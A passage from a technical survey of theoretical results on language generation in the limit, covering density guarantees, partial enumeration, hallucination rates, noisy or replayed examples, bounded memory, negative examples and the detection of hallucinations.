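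Kleinberg and Wei sketch a similar rule in which the learner responds to n with n + 1 or, if that is used, the next unused number after it. Under this rule, the adversary can show a long block of numbers in descending order, and the learner's responses are all larger than the numbers in the block. If each block is much longer than everything before it, the learner's lower density is zero. The learner therefore needs to respond with the smallest unused number instead.

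### How the learner returns to larger candidates

In general, the learner cannot tell so easily when a larger language is worth the risk. If it chose a language larger than K infinitely often, it could make infinitely many errors. Kleinberg and Wei therefore start from an algorithm that eventually chooses only languages contained in K and chooses K itself infinitely often.

The algorithm uses the chain of critical languages from the previous step, with duplicates removed. If every language in this chain contains the new example, the algorithm moves to the last one among the candidates it has considered so far. Otherwise, it moves back to the last language in the chain that contains the example.

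From some step on, K is in the chain. After that, the learner always uses K or a smaller language, because every example belongs to K and so none can make the learner go back past it.

To see why the learner keeps returning to K, suppose a smaller language M comes directly after K in the chain. The adversary must eventually show some string of K that M lacks. This string rules out M and all the languages after it, since they are subsets of M. K is then the last language in the chain that contains the string, so the learner returns to K. Before this happens, another language may take M's place directly after K, but it must come between K and M on the original list. This can happen only finitely many times in a row, so the adversary eventually rules out the language after K.

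These returns are not enough for a positive lower density, because the learner does not know when the next one will come and the adversary can claim a large part of the target in the meantime. In their first paper on density, Kleinberg and Wei solved this by having the learner fall back for a limited time to a larger language whenever its current language changed. They proved that for every countable collection, some learner of this kind is eventually valid and has a lower density of at least 1/8.

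### The best possible constant

In a later paper, Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration*, raised the constant to 1/2, which is optimal. Their learner reserves strings before it outputs them:

1. It compares the set it now uses with the set it used at the previous step and takes the larger one. From some step on, one of the two always contains the other.
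2. It reserves the next t unused strings from this larger set, where t is the number of the step.
3. It outputs the smallest unused string among all those it has reserved so far.

From some step on, both sets lie inside K, so all newly reserved strings are valid. Before that step, the learner has reserved only finitely many strings, so it can make only finitely many errors. Reserving strings also lets it keep using strings from a large set after it has moved to a smaller one.

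Kleinberg and Wei show that the learner gets half of the target by counting the strings the adversary takes first. If the adversary takes a reserved string, the learner's previous output was a smaller reserved string, because the learner always outputs the smallest one available. The learner therefore has at least one output for every reserved string it loses.

The adversary can also take a string w that the learner has not reserved. If the batch the learner reserved at the previous step lies below w, except perhaps for the string right after w, one can match w with that whole batch. If the learner instead reserved strings further beyond w, it must have skipped w because w was not in its set. The example w contradicts this set, so the learner returns to a larger set that it has used before. The last time it used that larger set, it reserved a batch of strings below w, so one can match w with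 that batch.

Each batch gets at most two such matches, and the batches keep growing, so unreserved strings make up a vanishing share of the total. Apart from these, the adversary takes no more strings than the learner, which gives a lower density of 1/2. A simpler proof matches single outputs instead of batches, but each output may then be matched to two of the adversary's strings, so the bound is only 1/3.

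No learner can guarantee covering more than half of the target language, even if it knows the target. Suppose the only candidate is the set of positive integers. The adversary usually shows the smallest number that neither it nor the learner has used. At steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, it instead shows the smallest of the learner's outputs that it has not yet shown. Without these steps, the adversary would never show the learner's outputs, so its enumeration would be incomplete.

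Until the two sides together have used all of the first N integers, the adversary gains a new one at every ordinary step. The learner gains at most one per step, so its total can exceed the adversary's only by about the number of special steps, which grows like log N. The learner therefore gets at most N/2 plus a logarithmic term. This limit comes from the rule that the learner may not repeat examples. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, note that the benchmark for a learner with C outputs per example would be C/(C + 1), or 90% for nine outputs.

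### When the examples cover only part of the target

So far, the adversary has had to show every string of K. In Kleinberg and Wei's model of partial enumeration, the adversary chooses an infinite subset C of K and shows only the strings in C. The learner must still eventually produce only unseen strings of K, but they need not belong to C.

The learner cannot always rely on a single candidate, because it may be unable to settle on one that lies inside the target. For example, suppose that for every positive integer n there is a candidate that contains all the positive integers except n. If the target lacks some odd number and the adversary shows only even numbers, the learner can never find out which odd number is missing.

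The learner can still generate with Kleinberg and Wei's method, which goes through the consistent candidates in order and intersects as many as it can while the result stays infinite. From some step on, the examples have contradicted every candidate before K that does not contain all of C. K and the remaining candidates before it all contain C, so their intersection is infinite and the learner includes K in it. If infinitely many candidates could be included, the learner stops after t of them at step t, which still includes K from some step on. Each output then belongs to K because it comes from an intersection that includes K.

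A refined version of this algorithm infinitely often uses an intersection that contains all of C, just as the earlier algorithm infinitely often returns to K. With the same method of reserving strings, this gives the following result:

If C has lower density α > 0 in K, the learner's outputs have lower density at least α/2 in K.

If the target is the set of positive integers and the adversary shows only the multiples of 5, then α is 0.2 and the learner covers at least a tenth of the target. When α = 1, the bound is again 1/2, even if C omits an infinite set of target strings that has density zero.

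The bound α/2 is also the best possible. Suppose the target K′ consists of a smaller candidate language K, which has density α in K′, and strings found in no other candidate. The adversary shows only the strings of K. Since the target could be K, the learner must eventually generate only strings in K, and the adversary can limit it to half of them, which is a share of α/2 of K′.

Partial enumeration rules out the original goal of identifying K, since two different candidates may both contain C. Kleinberg and Wei therefore require the learner to settle on sets that contain C and lie inside K. When C equals K, the only such set is K itself, so the requirement becomes exact breadth and remains impossible for every collection that violates Angluin's condition.

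Some identifiable collections also become unidentifiable under partial enumeration. One example contains the set of all integers plus one extra string, along with the one-sided rays, which lack that string. The collection is identifiable because the extra string distinguishes the largest language from the rays. Under partial enumeration, the adversary can withhold that string, and the learner must again tell the integers apart from their rays. More generally, Kleinberg and Wei prove that removing finitely many strings from all candidates never changes whether this weaker form of identification is possible, whereas removing a single string can make a collection unidentifiable in Gold's game.

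### Long gaps in a dense output

An output set can have density 1 and still contain arbitrarily long gaps. One example is the set of all positive integers except those from 2ᵏ to 2ᵏ + k, for every k ≥ 1. It has density 1 and lacks only 209 of the first million integers, but its gaps grow without limit.

If related strings lie close together, such a gap may represent a topic or style that the learner neglects. Kleinberg and Wei (2026) measure this with lower Banach density in *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*. Ordinary density considers only the first N strings, whereas lower Banach density takes the lowest share that the learner covers in any interval of N consecutive target strings, wherever it begins, and then the limit of that share as N grows. In the example, the lower Banach density is zero.

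There is a countable collection on which every eventually valid learner has lower Banach density zero for some target. The adversary tries to occupy a long interval one string at a time. The learner can prevent this by producing strings far ahead, but then the adversary switches to a larger candidate and tries again. If the learner could prevent it every time, these candidates would converge to a language that lacks infinitely many of the strings produced ahead, and the learner would be wrong infinitely often on that language. A valid learner must therefore eventually let the adversary succeed, and the adversary repeats this with ever longer intervals.

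Whether a collection allows this depends partly on its Cantor–Bendixson rank, a measure from topology. To find the rank, we repeatedly remove every candidate that has a tell-tale when compared only with the candidates still remaining. The rank is finite if no candidates are left after finitely many rounds. Kleinberg and Wei prove that for every collection of finite rank, a single learner achieves lower Banach density 1/2, the best possible value. The learner reserves strings near each new example, because extra outputs elsewhere cannot make up for a gap.

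The arithmetic progressions meet this condition. The first round leaves only the two-sided progressions. Among these, each has a tell-tale of two neighboring members, so the second round removes them all. A learner can therefore cover about half of every long stretch of the target, although this collection allows neither identification nor approximate breadth.

In two or more dimensions, Kleinberg and Wei represent strings as points on a grid and measure coverage in rectangles or boxes. The lower Banach density can then be zero even with only one candidate language, because the adversary can exploit large, thin rectangles that contain few points of the target, and no sequence of outputs can keep all of them balanced. If one ignores boxes with too few target points for their volume, a learner can again achieve a density arbitrarily close to 1/2 for every collection of finite rank.

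### The exact limit on local coverage

The result for finite rank leaves open how much of every long interval a learner can cover when the rank is infinite. Kleinberg and Wei answer this in one dimension by giving each target K a number b(K) that depends only on the candidates. They consider descending chains that start at K, such as K ⊋ L₁ ⊋ L₂, and use each chain to divide K into layers. In this example, the first layer contains the strings of K outside L₁, the second contains those of L₁ outside L₂, and the last contains those of L₂.

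For an interval J of consecutive strings of K, they count how many pairs of strings each layer contributes, and divide the total by the length of J:

score(J) = (1/|J|) · Σᵢ ⌊|Dᵢ ∩ J| / 2⌋

Here Dᵢ is the i-th layer, and the brackets mean rounding down. Suppose ten strings lie in layers of four, three, two and one. These layers contribute two, one, one and zero pairs, for a score of 0.4. If each string has its own layer, the score is zero. The rounding reflects the adversary's advantage. Strings outside a smaller candidate become safer only after the adversary rules out that candidate, which it can do by taking one of those strings first.

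To find b(K), Kleinberg and Wei arrange the chains in trees. If a tree continues below a candidate, every finite set of examples from that candidate must also fit some smaller candidate further down. They score each chain by its worst result on long intervals far from the origin, and each tree by its best chain. As the intervals become longer, the lowest tree score determines b(K).

A single learner achieves b(K) for every target in the collection, and no valid learner can guarantee more for any of them. Every value from 0 to 1/2 occurs for some target in some collection, so even a small loss of coverage can be unavoidable for a valid learner. In higher dimensions, one learner cannot always achieve the best value for every target, because covering one target better may require covering another worse. Kleinberg and Wei also characterize which combinations of values are possible if one again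 ignores boxes with too few target points.

Neither kind of density measures how the outputs are divided among groups of strings. Suppose the target is the set of positive integers and the learner always outputs the smallest unused number. If the adversary shows 2, 4, 6, ..., the learner responds with 1, 3, 5, .... The adversary can enumerate the whole target by occasionally showing a number the learner has already output, while nearly all the outputs remain odd. The learner then covers half of the integers but almost none of the even ones, although nearly all the examples are even. Representative generation separately requires the outputs to contain the groups in roughly the same proportions as the examples do.

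### Allowing errors at a vanishing rate

All these bounds require the learner's errors to end. Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations*, drop this requirement but still limit how often the learner can be wrong. They use three measures, which for a learner with one new string per step are as follows:

- Precision is the lower limit of the share of the learner's outputs so far that belong to the target.
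- Recall is the share of the target that the learner eventually outputs, measured as lower density.
- Tail precision is 1 if the learner makes only finitely many errors, and 0 otherwise.

A learner can have precision 1 and still make infinitely many errors. For example, if it is wrong only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, it makes 19 errors in the first million steps, and the fraction of its outputs that are wrong tends to zero.

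Such errors do not increase the guaranteed recall if the adversary shows the whole target and every output must be new. The proof of the 1/2 upper bound depends only on how quickly each side can claim strings, so it applies whether or not the learner is valid.

Allowing errors to continue forever helps when the adversary permanently withholds much of the target. Let α be the lower density and β the upper density of the shown strings in the target. Strauss and colleagues prove that a learner can achieve precision 1 and recall of at least max(1 − β, α/3). If the adversary shows a fifth of the target, so that α and β are both 0.2, this bound is 0.8, compared with 0.1 for a learner whose errors must end.

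The term 1 − β arises because the learner can output every string of the target that the adversary never shows. At steps 2, 4, 8 and so on, it outputs the first unused string in the list of all strings, whether or not that string seems valid. At all other steps it follows an eventually valid algorithm. The rare steps eventually reach every string that neither side has used. A learner whose errors must end cannot use this method, because the list may contain infinitely many invalid strings.

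Strauss and colleagues also relax the rule that every output must be new. If only a fixed share of outputs, less than 100%, must be new, the learner can use the remaining steps to copy the adversary's examples. It then covers everything the adversary shows, even if it copies slowly, because recall does not depend on when the learner outputs a string. The table gives the recall that a learner can guarantee with precision 1.

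| Outputs that must be new | Errors | Adversary shows the whole target | Adversary shows part of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | finitely many | 1/2 | α/2 |
| All | infinitely many, at a vanishing rate | 1/2 | max(1 − β, α/3) |
| A fixed share below 100% | finitely many | 1 | α |
| A fixed share below 100% | infinitely many, at a vanishing rate | 1 | 1 |

When the adversary shows only part of the target language, allowing a vanishing error rate restores full coverage only if the learner may also repeat some strings. Repetition alone is enough for full coverage if the adversary shows the whole target. Achieving recall 1 does not contradict the impossibility of exact breadth, because recall counts outputs over the whole run and ignores omissions of density zero.

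When every output must be new, allowing errors does not always give a better guarantee. If α and β are equal and above 2/3, the bound for a learner that eventually stops making errors is α/2, which is larger than the bound of max(1 − α, α/3) for a learner that may keep making them.

### Error rates that stay above zero

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) instead measures errors by the share of steps at which the learner's output is invalid. The hallucination rate is the upper limit of this share. The adversary must show a different string at every step, because it could otherwise increase the rate by repeating examples, which give the learner no new information.

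For countable collections, a positive error rate is unnecessary, since a learner can already reach density 1/2 with finitely many errors. For uncountable collections, it can make the difference between success and failure. Panigrahi and colleagues construct a collection on which every learner makes infinitely many errors for some target, but some learner keeps the rate at zero. For every β between 0 and 1, excluding 0, they also construct a collection that a learner can generate with hallucination rate β but not with any lower rate. (This β is an error rate, unrelated to the density in the previous formula.)

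For some collections, no generator can guarantee an error rate below 1. One example is the collection of all infinite sets of positive integers, for which the adversary described earlier makes every output wrong.

More errors do not necessarily allow more coverage either. Panigrahi and colleagues construct a collection that a learner can generate with finitely many errors, but on which no learner can guarantee a positive upper density, however many errors it makes. They also show that for any density α from 0 to 1/2 and any positive rate β up to 1, there is a collection that a learner can generate with lower density α and hallucination rate β. On that collection, no learner can guarantee a lower hallucination rate, even by giving up coverage, or an upper density above α, even by making more errors. For instance, with α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, a learner can cover 30% of the target while being wrong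 at 20% of the steps, and no learner can guarantee an improvement in either figure.

Most of a learner's distinct outputs can be invalid even when its hallucination rate is low, because it may repeat an output until the adversary shows that string. If it outputs one valid string 990 times and ten invalid strings once each, only 1% of its 1,000 steps are errors, but ten of its eleven distinct outputs are invalid. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore also study learners that may never repeat an output, for which the share of steps that are errors equals the share of distinct outputs that are invalid. They find the same separate limits on coverage and error rate, though they need different collections to prove it.

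## Noisy, missing and recycled examples, and limited memory

Except in the results on partial enumeration, we have so far assumed that every example belongs to the target K, that every string of K appears at some step, and that the learner remembers everything it has seen. The proof that critical languages lead to valid outputs uses each assumption at a different point, so it needs a different fix depending on which assumption fails.

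### Finitely many false examples

The proof relies on K being consistent at every step, and one example from outside K makes K inconsistent forever. For instance, the candidates could be the earlier list of all positive integers and the multiples of 3, 2, 4 and 8, with the multiples of 2 as the target. If the adversary includes the number 7, only the first candidate contains both 7 and the even numbers. The learner therefore generates from all positive integers, and outputs 1 at every later step because 1 never appears as an example.

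Raman and Raman introduced false examples to the generation game in *Generation from Noisy Examples* (2025) and proved that every countable collection remains generatable if only finitely many examples are false. In *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025), Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues describe the learner as using only the second half of the examples it has seen, which from some step on contains no false ones.

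Mehrotra and colleagues give another method, which changes the list of candidate languages instead of the examples. They add every language that can be made from a candidate by inserting finitely many strings and removing finitely many others. The enlarged list is still countable and includes the set of strings the adversary shows, so Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm eventually outputs only unseen members of that set. The only invalid strings in the set are the false examples, which the learner can no longer output once the adversary has shown them all. The method also handles finitely many omitted strings and needs only membership queries, which answers a question Raman and Raman left open.

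A learner that must name a candidate inside the target cannot use this method, because the modified languages are not candidates. Suppose the candidates are T ∪ {a} and T ∪ {b}, where T is an infinite set that contains neither a nor b. If the adversary shows all of T as well as a and b, the target could be either candidate, with the other candidate's extra string as the one false example. Neither candidate lies inside the other, so whichever one the learner names may not lie inside the target. A learner that outputs strings can generate from T, which both candidates contain.

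### Why the first false example matters more than the second

For countable collections, Raman and Raman also bound the number of examples the learner needs. The bound depends on the target and the number of false examples, but not on the order of the examples. Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang showed in *Language Generation in the Limit: Noise, Loss, and Feedback* (2026) that a bound that does not depend on the number of false examples is possible only if the learner could generate without any examples, because all the examples up to the bound might be false.

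For uncountable collections, even one false example can remove the bound. *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit* (Li and Zhang, 2026, not the Li and Zhang of *GenLimitLib*) shows this with an infinite grid whose cells are the strings. Each language is a union of one or more whole columns. Without false examples, the learner is never wrong if it outputs cells from the first example's column.

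Now suppose that one example may be false and the adversary shows one cell from each of a hundred columns. If the learner outputs a cell from one of these columns, the target may consist of the other 99. If it outputs a cell from any other column, the target may lack that column. Li and Zhang combine infinitely many such cases, using more and more columns, into a single target on which the learner can err after arbitrarily many examples. The learner can still generate in the limit by waiting for two examples from the same column, but the adversary can delay these arbitrarily long.

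If uniform generation is possible with at most one false example, it is possible with any fixed number of them, though the bound may rise. Let Dᵢ be the size of the largest set of examples for which at least one candidate lacks at most i of them, and all such candidates have only finitely many strings in common. D₀ is the closure dimension, and uniform generation with at most i false examples is possible exactly when Dᵢ is finite. Li and Zhang prove that Dᵢ is less than (Dᵢ₋₁ + 1)² for every i ≥ 2.

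Suppose D₁ is 9, and consider 100 examples of which some candidate lacks at most two. Divide them into ten groups of ten so that this candidate lacks at most one example in each group. Since D₁ is 9, the candidates that lack at most one example of a given group have infinitely many strings in common. Pick one such string for each group, all different. A candidate that lacks at most two of the 100 examples lacks two in at most one group, so it contains at least nine of the ten picked strings. Again since D₁ is 9, all candidates that contain at least nine of the picked strings have infinitely many strings in common. The learner can therefore generate safely after 100 examples, and D₂ is at most 99.

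The same equivalence holds for non-uniform generation but not for generation in the limit. For every i, Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang found a collection that a learner can generate in the limit with i false examples but not with i + 1. These collections are all uncountable, since a learner can generate any countable collection in the limit despite any finite number of false examples.

### Infinitely many false examples

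If the adversary can alternate between two disjoint candidate languages forever, the learner cannot tell which one is the target. Mehrotra and colleagues show that every countable collection remains generatable if the share of false examples among the first n tends to zero as n grows, but that for any constant share between 0 and 1, some finite collection is not generatable.

For c = 0.1, eleven candidates are enough to make generation impossible. Each candidate contains every positive integer except those with a particular remainder on division by 11, and each omits a different remainder. The adversary shows 1, 2, 3 and so on. Whichever candidate is the target, only about one example in eleven is false. But every positive integer is missing from one of the candidates, so at least one candidate lacks infinitely many of the learner's outputs. If that candidate is the target, the learner makes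 infinitely many errors. Ten candidates would not be enough, because a collection of at most 1/c candidates always remains generatable.

When the share of false examples tends to zero, this cannot happen. If the share of examples outside each of finitely many candidate languages tends to zero, infinitely many examples belong to all of them, and the learner can generate from their intersection. However, the learner cannot tell from finitely many examples whether a share will tend to zero, and a wrong candidate may pass and fail any test for this infinitely often.

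The learner of Mehrotra and colleagues therefore ranks the candidates, at first by list position, and moves a candidate down whenever it lacks too many of the examples. The target moves down only finitely often, so a candidate that keeps moving down eventually ranks below it. At each step, the learner intersects the candidates in order of rank as long as the result stays infinite. This works even if the adversary also omits infinitely many strings of the target.

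Breadth is more fragile. Finitely many false or omitted strings do not reduce the share of the target that a learner can cover over a whole run, so Kleinberg and Wei's guarantee of 1/2 still holds. But if there are infinitely many false examples, then for some collections no valid learner covers a positive share, however rare those examples become.

A collection of just two candidates, all the positive integers and the primes, is enough to show this. The adversary shows the primes in order, except that at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on it shows the next number that is not prime. This sequence is allowed for either target, since every example is true if the target is all the positive integers, and false examples appear at a vanishing rate if it is the primes. A valid learner must therefore eventually output only primes, which have density zero among the integers. With clean data, the first non-prime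 would have shown that the target was all the positive integers.

Restricting the order of the examples restores some breadth. Mehrotra and colleagues consider adversaries whose n-th example, if true, must be among the first M·n strings of the target, for some fixed M. They compare this to curriculum learning, in which developers train a model on easier material first. For example, if the target is all the positive integers, the adversary cannot just list the primes in order, because the n-th prime eventually exceeds M·n. Under this rule, a learner can cover a share of the target arbitrarily close to 1/(2M), even if the adversary omits some of the target's strings and a vanishing share of its examples are false. For some finite collections, no learner can cover more than 1/M.

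### Omitted strings

Omissions affect a different step of the proof, the one showing that K becomes critical. K becomes critical because the adversary eventually shows strings that rule out every earlier candidate that does not contain K. Suppose the target is the multiples of 3 and the even numbers come first on the list. Only an odd multiple of 3 can rule out the even numbers. If the adversary omits all odd multiples of 3, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner generates from the even numbers forever.

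Charikar and Pabbaraju's greedy learner avoids this problem because its bound holds for any distinct examples from the target. Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang used this to show that generation in the limit is still possible for every countable collection when examples are omitted, as long as infinitely many strings remain. Kleinberg and Wei's method for partial enumeration gives the same result. Bai and colleagues also proved that omissions never change which collections allow uniform or non-uniform generation. But Mehrotra and colleagues point out that the greedy approach can fail with as few as two false examples, so they needed the ranking method for data with both omissions and false examples.

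Generation in the limit from uncountable collections can depend on a single string. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) describes an example by Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang that combines two families. Languages in the first contain 0 and all integers above some point, while those in the second lack 0 and contain all negative integers. Either kind may contain any other integers. With complete data, a learner can succeed by producing larger and larger numbers if 0 has appeared and increasingly negative ones otherwise, but no learner succeeds if the adversary may omit 0.

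### When the learner's own outputs return as examples

Racca and colleagues study a learner whose earlier outputs can come back as examples. They propose this replay model as a simple version of training on web text that language models wrote. Researchers associate such training with model collapse, a decline in quality and variety over successive models. At each step, the adversary shows either a string of K or any earlier output of the learner, valid or not. For generation in the limit, the adversary must still show every string of K.

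The adversary can now show infinitely many false examples, but only ones that the learner has already output. Any other example must be true. The learner's own outputs can therefore make later examples unreliable. In the example with the even numbers and the multiples of 3, seeing the number 3 would normally rule out the even numbers. If the learner has already output 3, seeing it no longer rules them out, because it may be a replay.

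Racca and colleagues repair the algorithm by keeping such evidence out of the learner's output. For each pair of candidates it is considering, the learner finds the smallest string it has not yet output that belongs to the later candidate but not to the earlier one. It never outputs this string while both candidates remain possible. If the later candidate is K, the adversary must eventually show the string. Since the learner has not output it, the string counts as a true example and rules out the earlier candidate.

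A critical language must now contain all the examples that are certainly true and lie inside every earlier candidate that also contains them, except for strings the learner has already output. These exceptions cause no errors because the learner produces only strings that are new to it. At any step the learner protects only finitely many strings, so an infinite language always contains others it can output. The algorithm uses only membership queries and generates from every countable collection.

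Bounds on the number of distinct examples a learner needs do not always hold when the adversary can replay the learner's outputs as examples. Consider a collection containing the set of all positive integers and, for each n, the language that consists of 1 to n, zero and all negative integers. Suppose a learner needs d distinct examples if the target is the set of positive integers. The adversary shows 1 to d, then keeps repeating the learner's latest output. These examples all fit the set of positive integers, so the learner must keep producing new positive integers. But the same examples are also allowed if the target is the language with n = d, because every example after the first d is a replay. The learner's outputs then lie outside the target, even after the number of distinct examples exceeds any bound the learner has for it.

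Any collection that has a uniform bound without replay also has one with replay. If d distinct examples are enough without replay, the learner can repeat its first example until it has seen d distinct ones. That example is true, so the learner outputs no false string in the meantime that could be replayed to it.

| Task | Finite collections | Countable collections | All collections |
|---|---|---|---|
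| Uniform generation | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| Non-uniform generation | no effect | replay can prevent it | replay can prevent it |
| Generation in the limit | no effect | no effect | replay can prevent it |
| Naming a candidate inside the target | replay can prevent it | replay can prevent it | replay can prevent it |

### Naming a candidate under replay

In the last row of the table, the learner names a candidate at each step and must eventually name only candidates inside K. The adversary may replay any string from any candidate the learner has named. In *GenLimitLib*, Li and Zhang show that the learner's task can be impossible with only three candidates, one fewer than in the example of Racca and colleagues. The three languages come from *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues, 2026), which used them to study forgetful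 learners.

The candidates are T ∪ {a, b}, T ∪ {a, c} and T ∪ {b, c}, where T is infinite and does not contain a, b or c. The adversary first shows a string of T. Suppose the learner names T ∪ {a, b}. The adversary then shows every string of T, along with a, b and c. This sequence is valid for both of the other candidates, because b is a replay if the target is T ∪ {a, c}, and a is a replay if the target is T ∪ {b, c}. The learner must therefore eventually name a candidate that lies inside both. No candidate does, because the two share only T and c, and every candidate contains two of a, b and c. The other first guesses fail by symmetry.

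Li and Zhang extend this argument to an exact criterion for finite collections. After the first example x, the possible targets are the candidates that contain x. Once the learner has named a candidate L, any string in L could be a replay, so the learner may be unable to distinguish possible targets that contain the same strings outside L. The criterion groups such targets together. A learner can succeed exactly when, for every possible x, it can choose L so that the members of each group all contain some common candidate. In the three-language example, adding T to the list is enough because every other candidate contains T.

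### What GenLimitLib has checked

Li and Zhang's *GenLimitLib* examines 405 claims from 30 papers. Its Lean proofs cover 217 of them in full and 82 in part. Of the other 106, Li and Zhang classify 63 as outside the library's present scope, describe 14 as inconsistent or contradicted as currently stated, and say five have gaps in the proof or missing details. They developed the Lean code with OpenAI's Codex, and human researchers then audited it. The audits matter because Lean can verify a proof of a formal statement but not that the statement matches the one in the paper.

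One of the errors is in Charikar and Pabbaraju's paper on Pareto-optimal generation. Their procedure inserts languages into an ordered list one at a time. For each new language, it stores a group of languages that includes the new one and has the largest finite intersection, along with the size of that intersection. They claim in the proof that the stored group remains the best choice after later insertions.

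Two disjoint languages A and B are a counterexample to this claim. When the procedure inserts A, no group has a finite intersection, so it stores an empty group and the size 0. It then places B before A. A and B together now have a finite intersection, but the group stored for A is still empty. Li and Zhang's repair drops the claim about the group and keeps only the stored size as an upper bound, which is enough for the main theorem and leaves the algorithm and its guarantee unchanged.

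Li and Zhang also solve a special case of an open problem from the work on counting errors. The case covers collections built like the earlier example with infinitely many rows of strings, where a learner with a short waiting time makes extra errors. Whenever the examples fit one language and all later ones, the learner can output a string that only that language contains or one that only the later languages contain. Li and Zhang prove that the possible sequences of these choices give exactly the best trade-offs between the number of errors and the time of the last error.

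### Generating without remembering the examples

Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues study a memoryless learner, which sees only the current example and outputs an infinite set. If the adversary may repeat a string forever, it can force infinitely many errors by repeating any string to which the learner responds with an invalid set. But if each string appears only finitely often, such a learner can generate from every countable collection.

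Applying Charikar and Pabbaraju's greedy rule to the current example alone shows why. When the n-th string in the list of all strings appears, the learner applies the rule to the first n candidates, with that string as the only example. Once n is at least K's position in the list of candidates, the learner skips K only if the example lies in a finite intersection of K with earlier candidates. There are finitely many such intersections, so only finitely many strings of K lead to an invalid output. The output has to be a set because a learner that always responds to x with the same string y has no way to check whether y has already appeared.

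Forgetting does more harm when the goal is breadth. Kleinberg and colleagues measure breadth by the density of the output set, which must be high at infinitely many steps but not necessarily at every step. A learner that remembers everything can reach density 1 for every countable collection, but one without memory cannot guarantee any positive density in general. For k candidate languages, the highest density it can guarantee is 1 divided by the largest binomial coefficient of k − 1, which is 1/6 for five candidates.

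The 1/6 comes from a case where K consists of six equally dense parts, and each part also belongs to a different pair of the other four candidates. From an example in one part, the learner can infer that the target is K or one of the two candidates in that pair. After all but finitely many examples, its output must belong to all three, which have only that part in common.

Remembering a fixed number of the most recent examples, even 1,000, does not improve the guarantee, because the adversary can separate informative examples with long runs of uninformative ones. Letting the learner choose which examples to keep does improve it. With five candidates, keeping one example raises the guarantee to 1/3, keeping two raises it to 1/2, and keeping three raises it to 1.

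Kleinberg and colleagues also consider identification by a learner that remembers only its last guess. Such a learner can fail on a collection of three languages, although every finite collection is identifiable with full memory. It succeeds on every finite collection if its final guess may differ from K in finitely many strings.

In *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit*, Flammarion, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) instead limit the learner's memory in bits. Their candidates are the languages that a finite automaton with at most s states can recognize, over an alphabet of k letters. Since this collection is finite, a learner with enough memory can identify the target language K, but their method needs memory exponential in s. With memory polynomial in s and k, a learner can still settle on a subset of K that contains every string in K longer than 2s − 2. For ten states and two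 letters, this subset is missing at most 524,287 strings, each with at most 18 letters.

This learner goes through the candidates in a fixed order and moves on when the latest example contradicts its current one. It can forget earlier examples because, if K contains infinitely many strings that the current candidate lacks, the adversary will always show another. If K contains only finitely many such strings, they may all have appeared before the learner reaches that candidate.

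Flammarion and colleagues prove that a learner with so little memory must miss many short strings. For any ε > 0, a learner that misses at most k^((1−ε)s) strings needs a number of bits that grows exponentially in εs. In the proof, a sender encodes a long sequence of letters in the examples, runs the learner on them and passes the learner's memory to a receiver. If the learner misses few enough strings, the receiver can continue the run and recover any chosen letter from the result, so the memory must be about as long as the sequence.

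## What negative examples and feedback add

For countable collections, a learner that sees only strings of the target can generate valid strings and even cover half of the target, but it can achieve exact breadth only if the collection satisfies Angluin's condition. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that a learner that also sees every string outside the target, labelled as such, can achieve exact breadth for every countable collection.

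### Exact breadth from labelled strings

The learner follows Gold's rule for identification from labelled data by always guessing the first candidate on the list that agrees with all the labels so far. The labels eventually contradict every wrong candidate listed before the target K, so a learner that uses its guess as its output set reaches exact breadth.

Labels let a learner identify the target in the collection of sets formed by removing at most one number from the positive integers. Suppose the learner's list begins with the set of all positive integers, followed by the set without 1, the set without 2 and so on. If the target is the set without 6, positive examples never rule out the first candidate, because it contains every number in the target. With labels, the learner eventually sees 6 marked "out", which leaves only the set without 6. If the target is the set of all positive integers,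 the learner's first guess is correct and no label contradicts it. With positive examples alone, an adversary can defeat any learner by skipping a number and returning to it later. With labels, the adversary can delay 6 but must eventually reveal whether it is in the target.

The learner needs few of the negative examples. Suppose K is in position z on the list of candidates. Positive examples rule out every earlier candidate that lacks a string of K, so the learner needs a negative example only for each earlier candidate that properly contains K. Therefore z − 1 well-chosen negative examples are enough, together with the usual enumeration of K. The learner does not know which strings these are or whether it has already seen them.

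Kalavasis and colleagues also study labelled examples drawn at random. In this setting, for every countable collection of languages, the probability that the learner fails to achieve exact breadth can decrease exponentially with the number of examples.

### Detecting hallucinations

Checking another system's outputs is a separate task from producing valid ones. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, model it as a game in which an adversary picks a target K from the candidate languages, an enumeration of K, and a set G of everything a language model can output. G need not be one of the candidates. At each step, the detector sees one more example from K and can check finitely many strings for membership in G or in any candidate. It then declares whether G hallucinates, meaning that G contains a string outside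 K. The detector succeeds if its verdict is correct from some step on.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that, for a countable collection, hallucinations can be detected from positive examples exactly when the collection is identifiable. Given an identifier, a detector can take its current guess at each step t and check the first t strings in a fixed list of all strings. The detector reports a hallucination if any of these strings belongs to G but not to the guess. Once the guess settles on K, there are no more false alarms, and if G contains an invalid string, the check eventually reaches it.

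For the converse, the identifier runs a separate copy of the detector on each of the first t candidates, treating the candidate as the set G. It guesses the first candidate that fits the examples and that the detector accepts. The examples eventually rule out every candidate before K that lacks a string of K. Any other wrong candidate before K properly contains K, so the detector eventually rejects it. The detector eventually accepts K, so the identifier settles on K.

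When the collection consists of the positive integers with at most one number removed, every detector fails on the set G of all positive integers. As in the argument against exact breadth, the adversary skips one number at a time, and shows it only after the detector declares a hallucination. If the detector never does so for some skipped number, the target lacks that number and the detector accepts an invalid set forever. If it always does, the adversary eventually shows every number, so the target is G and the detector has raised infinitely many false alarms.

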